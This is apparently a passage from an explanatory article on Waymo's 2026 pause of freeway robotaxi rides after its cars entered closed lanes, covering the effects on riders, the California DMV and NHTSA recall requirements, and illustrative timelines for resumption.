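In ordinary traffic, a rider who wants to be at the airport by noon would have to leave at about 10:00 without freeways, instead of 11:00. The estimated surface times may be slightly too long, because the middle row implies that freeways cut ride times by 52 percent, while Waymo said they could cut them by up to half. The estimates also exclude the wait for the car, which may have had to take a slower route too.

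The fare could rise as well. If Waymo charged a hypothetical 30 cents per minute and based the fare on the surface-street route, the extra 61 minutes would add about $18, before any change in demand.

A rider could replace part of the two-hour ride by taking a Waymo to a station and continuing by train, but would have to change vehicles with luggage. Waymo has offered Bay Area riders a $2.85 credit for combining a robotaxi ride with eligible public transport within two hours.

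### How many riders were affected

Waymo has not published the share of its rides that used freeways, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people the pause affected. That share could be small, even though most of the five markets are large, because access was limited and many city rides are too short to need a freeway.

The share of rides that used freeways also determines how much the pause strained the rest of the service. In a hypothetical example, an average city ride takes 15 minutes and a freeway ride takes 30, or 60 once it moves to surface streets. The cars would need about 4 percent more time to carry the same riders if 2 percent of rides had used freeways, and about 18 percent more if 10 percent had. An 18 percent increase would be enough for other riders to notice longer waits unless Waymo had spare cars.

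It is also unclear whether ridership or revenue fell. Waymo's weekly ride totals for May and November are rounded too coarsely to show the effect of a pause. The fleet grew between those months, so new riders in cities such as Denver and Las Vegas could offset a loss of longer trips in San Francisco or Los Angeles in the totals. Revenue could have fallen more than ridership, because the trips most likely to disappear were long ones with higher fares.

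## What must happen before freeway rides return

Waymo calls the pause temporary and says it is working with the California DMV and "other state officials" to end it, but has given no date. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that the DMV had not set one either. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the cars were still off freeways on 30 November. Experts were wondering why freeways seemed to be the hardest roads for driverless cars when they should have been the easiest.

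Waymo has to finish the software remedy for its closed-lane recall before freeway rides return in any of its five freeway markets. In California, it also has to satisfy the DMV, and completing the recall may not be enough to do that.

### California's condition

The order will stay in force until "Waymo demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions," DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in a statement carried by ABC News. Those actions must address the deficiencies that led to the order. The word "effective" matters because Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, after the company had taken corrective action in June. A description of new software is therefore unlikely to be enough without evidence that it works.

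Under the California DMV's deployment rules, Waymo can ask the department to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction. The DMV both issued the order and judges the evidence, and the rules don't require it to consult outside experts or the public.

The rules set no deadline for the DMV to decide whether to lift a restriction, and they provide no specific way to contest a refusal. They do set deadlines for other steps. The DMV has 30 business days to tell a manufacturer whether a permit application is complete, and 21 days to hold a hearing on an immediate restriction. The words "shall lift" apply only once the DMV is satisfied, so they would not help Waymo argue that the DMV should be satisfied.

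Waymo probably does not need to file a new permit application. The rules require an amended application, with a fee of $3,275, when a manufacturer wants to use a type of road that its permit does not cover. But Waymo's permit covered freeways before the order, and the rules have a separate procedure for lifting a restriction.

The California DMV could also let Waymo return to freeways in steps. The new enforcement powers it announced in April include limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV could replace the full ban with one of these limits, or let Waymo test empty driverless cars on freeways before carrying passengers there. It has not said whether it is considering either option.

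### What evidence could Waymo offer?

The DMV has not published a list of tests that Waymo must pass, and the rules set no minimum number of miles. But the DMV can require Waymo to identify every incident of the same kind, explain what contributed to each and give the software version. The agency could then check whether the cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn were running the June remedy.

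Waymo could run its new software on recordings of the autumn entries to check whether it recognises the closures that the old version missed. The test would be weaker evidence about closures that Waymo's engineers have never seen, since they may have adjusted the software until it passed on those recordings. A simulation also has to generate part of the scene, rather than replay it, once the simulated car takes a different path from the real one.

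The order allows freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel, which would provide new cases. Waymo could send these cars past construction sites every night, so they would encounter far more cones than in ordinary service. The specialist should take over before the car enters a closed lane, so Waymo would have to count those takeovers and estimate what the car would have done without them.

The number and variety of closures the cars passed during a period without incidents would be more useful evidence than the period alone. In late September, Waymo could have shown the DMV three months without a listed closed-lane event, yet its cars entered closed lanes in October and November.

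### Does the proof have to cover emergency vehicles?

According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway hazards." This list is broader than Groveman's published statement, which refers only to the deficiencies behind the order. Potter does not quote a DMV official for it.

Waymo certainly has to correct how its cars handle construction zones, because the DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on them. It probably also has to correct how they respond to emergency vehicles, because KQED reported that the police traffic break on Interstate 280 contributed to the order. Waymo would struggle to argue that it had corrected every problem behind the order if its cars might still try to pass a line of patrol cars.

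The phrase "other roadway hazards" is less clear. It could mean the debris that officers were clearing during the traffic break, or anything a car might meet on a freeway. The rules tie lifting a restriction to the problems that led to it, so Waymo could object if the DMV asked for proof about an unrelated hazard.

If emergency vehicles are included, the remedy for the closed-lane recall may not be enough, and Waymo may have to show the DMV a correction that neither November recall requires. Neither recall clearly covers a traffic break, and Waymo described the June software's improved response to emergency vehicles only for cars that might be in a construction zone.

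### What the federal recall requires

Rivers reported that recall 26E086 still had no final remedy on 30 November. Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The pause removes the immediate danger but does not correct the software, so Waymo still has to report a permanent remedy.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May recall of robotaxis that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo had already tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but it was still developing the final remedy. In its reply, NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended recall report. The same requirement should apply to the later closed-lane recall.

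Waymo's July report on the construction-zone recall is a useful guide to what the new amendment may contain. In that report, which NHTSA published, Waymo described what the new software did differently, when the cars received it and how newly built vehicles would get it. Waymo did not include test results and left the field for the defect's cause blank. If the new amendment were equally brief, the public would learn what Waymo had changed but not how well the changes worked.

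NHTSA does not have to approve the remedy before the cars return to freeways. Under US recall law, the manufacturer chooses the remedy, and NHTSA can investigate if it seems inadequate. In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's recall and asked the company to check that the details matched its own records. Waymo then began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. The amended report describing the finished remedy is dated a week later.

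Waymo's recalls have reached this stage at different speeds:

| Recall | Date of Waymo's report | State of the remedy at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | All affected cars had new software |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | Temporary limits in place, final remedy under development |
| Freeway construction zones | 12 June 2026 | Freeway driving restricted, final remedy under development |
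| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | Cars off freeways, final remedy under development |
| Police directing traffic at intersections | 19 November 2026 | Waymo had completed the update on 6 November |

The school-bus recall shows the weakness of checking a remedy only after its release. Some cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo reported that every affected car already had the corrected software. About eleven months later, NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether that correction had failed.

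The DMV, by contrast, must lift its order before driverless cars can return to California's freeways. It has a reason to wait for the federal remedy, because an open recall of the driving system is itself a ground for restricting a permit. The rules don't forbid the DMV from lifting the order while the recall is open, but it would then be allowing freeway driving with a defect that Waymo had reported and not yet corrected.

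### Could Phoenix, Miami or Austin reopen first?

California's ban does not apply outside the state, as Dnistran notes, so Waymo could return to freeways in Arizona, Florida or Texas without the DMV's permission. Once Waymo has a remedy for the recall, no publicly known order would prevent this. It could also try to return earlier with a narrower temporary measure, such as keeping cars off freeways with planned closures. That would be hard to defend, because Waymo made a similar change on 6 November and three cars entered closed lanes three days later.

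Waymo has good reasons to reopen another market first. Riders there would get their faster trips back, and the company could collect evidence from driverless cars on freeways, which it cannot do in California. Waymo also took this approach in July, when it restored freeway rides in Phoenix before other markets.

If a car entered a closed lane in Phoenix, it would weaken Waymo's case in California, since cars in both places are likely to run much the same software. It would also endanger a road crew in a state where six cars drove into construction zones in April. Waiting for the DMV would give Waymo a second judgement on the remedy before it put riders on any freeway.

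Gathering useful evidence from Phoenix alone might also take a long time. If Waymo counted each car as one event, the 11 autumn events happened on at most seven of 40 days, or 17.5 percent. At that rate, if the new software made no difference and each day was independent, the chance of *n* days in a row without an entry would be (1 − 0.175)^*n*, which falls below 5 percent after 16 days.

That calculation assumes that Waymo has resumed all its freeway driving. In November 2025, Phoenix had about a fifth of the cars in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. If it also had a fifth of the freeway driving and of the risk, the daily chance of an entry there would be 3.5 percent, and Waymo would need about 84 days of driving there without one to reach the same 5 percent. That would be evidence that the software had improved, but the quiet summer showed that a period without entries does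 not mean the problem is solved.

Waymo could shorten the wait by driving past more closures, but using driverless cars to do so would deliberately expose road workers to software it was still checking. Tests with specialists are safer, so an early return in Phoenix may be best used to confirm a fix that has already passed those tests.

### How long did the first pause last?

In the first pause, freeway driving began to resume after 37 days and Waymo announced the return of rides after 71. The same intervals, counted from 11 November, give these dates:

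| Step in the first pause | Date | Days after the restriction | Same interval from 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo restricts freeway driving | 19 May | 0 | 11 November |
| Waymo begins updating the cars | 16 June | 28 | 9 December |
| Waymo begins resuming freeway operations | 25 June | 37 | 18 December |
| All driverless cars have the new software | 29 June | 41 | 22 December |
| Freeway rides return in Phoenix | 29 July | 71 | 21 January 2027 |

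On 30 November, day 19 of the pause, Waymo had no remedy, but it was not necessarily behind its earlier schedule. In the first pause, it began updating the cars on day 28.

Still, 21 January is an illustration, not a forecast. The first remedy did not keep cars out of closed lanes, so Waymo has reason to test the next one for longer. It also has to correct both generations of its driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

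The comparison is even weaker for California. There is no clear evidence that Waymo needed the DMV's permission to return in July, although Groveman's mention of "prior restrictions" leaves some doubt. After 71 days, freeway rides also resumed only in Phoenix, and the Bay Area still had none the next day. Even without the DMV's order, a repeat of the first pause would bring freeway rides back to California some time after 21 January.

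The ban on driverless tests could further delay the return of freeway rides. In the first pause, rides returned 34 days after Waymo first resumed freeway driving, and the company probably used some of that time to run cars without public passengers. It cannot do that on California freeways until the DMV allows it.

Suppose Waymo had a remedy ready on 9 December, gave the DMV its evidence that day and received permission 30 days later, on 8 January. If it then drove for another 34 days without public passengers, rides would return on 11 February. The 30-day review is hypothetical, and each extra day of review would delay the return by a day. Waymo could save time by running the driverless stage in Phoenix during the DMV's review, if the DMV accepted results from Arizona's roads.
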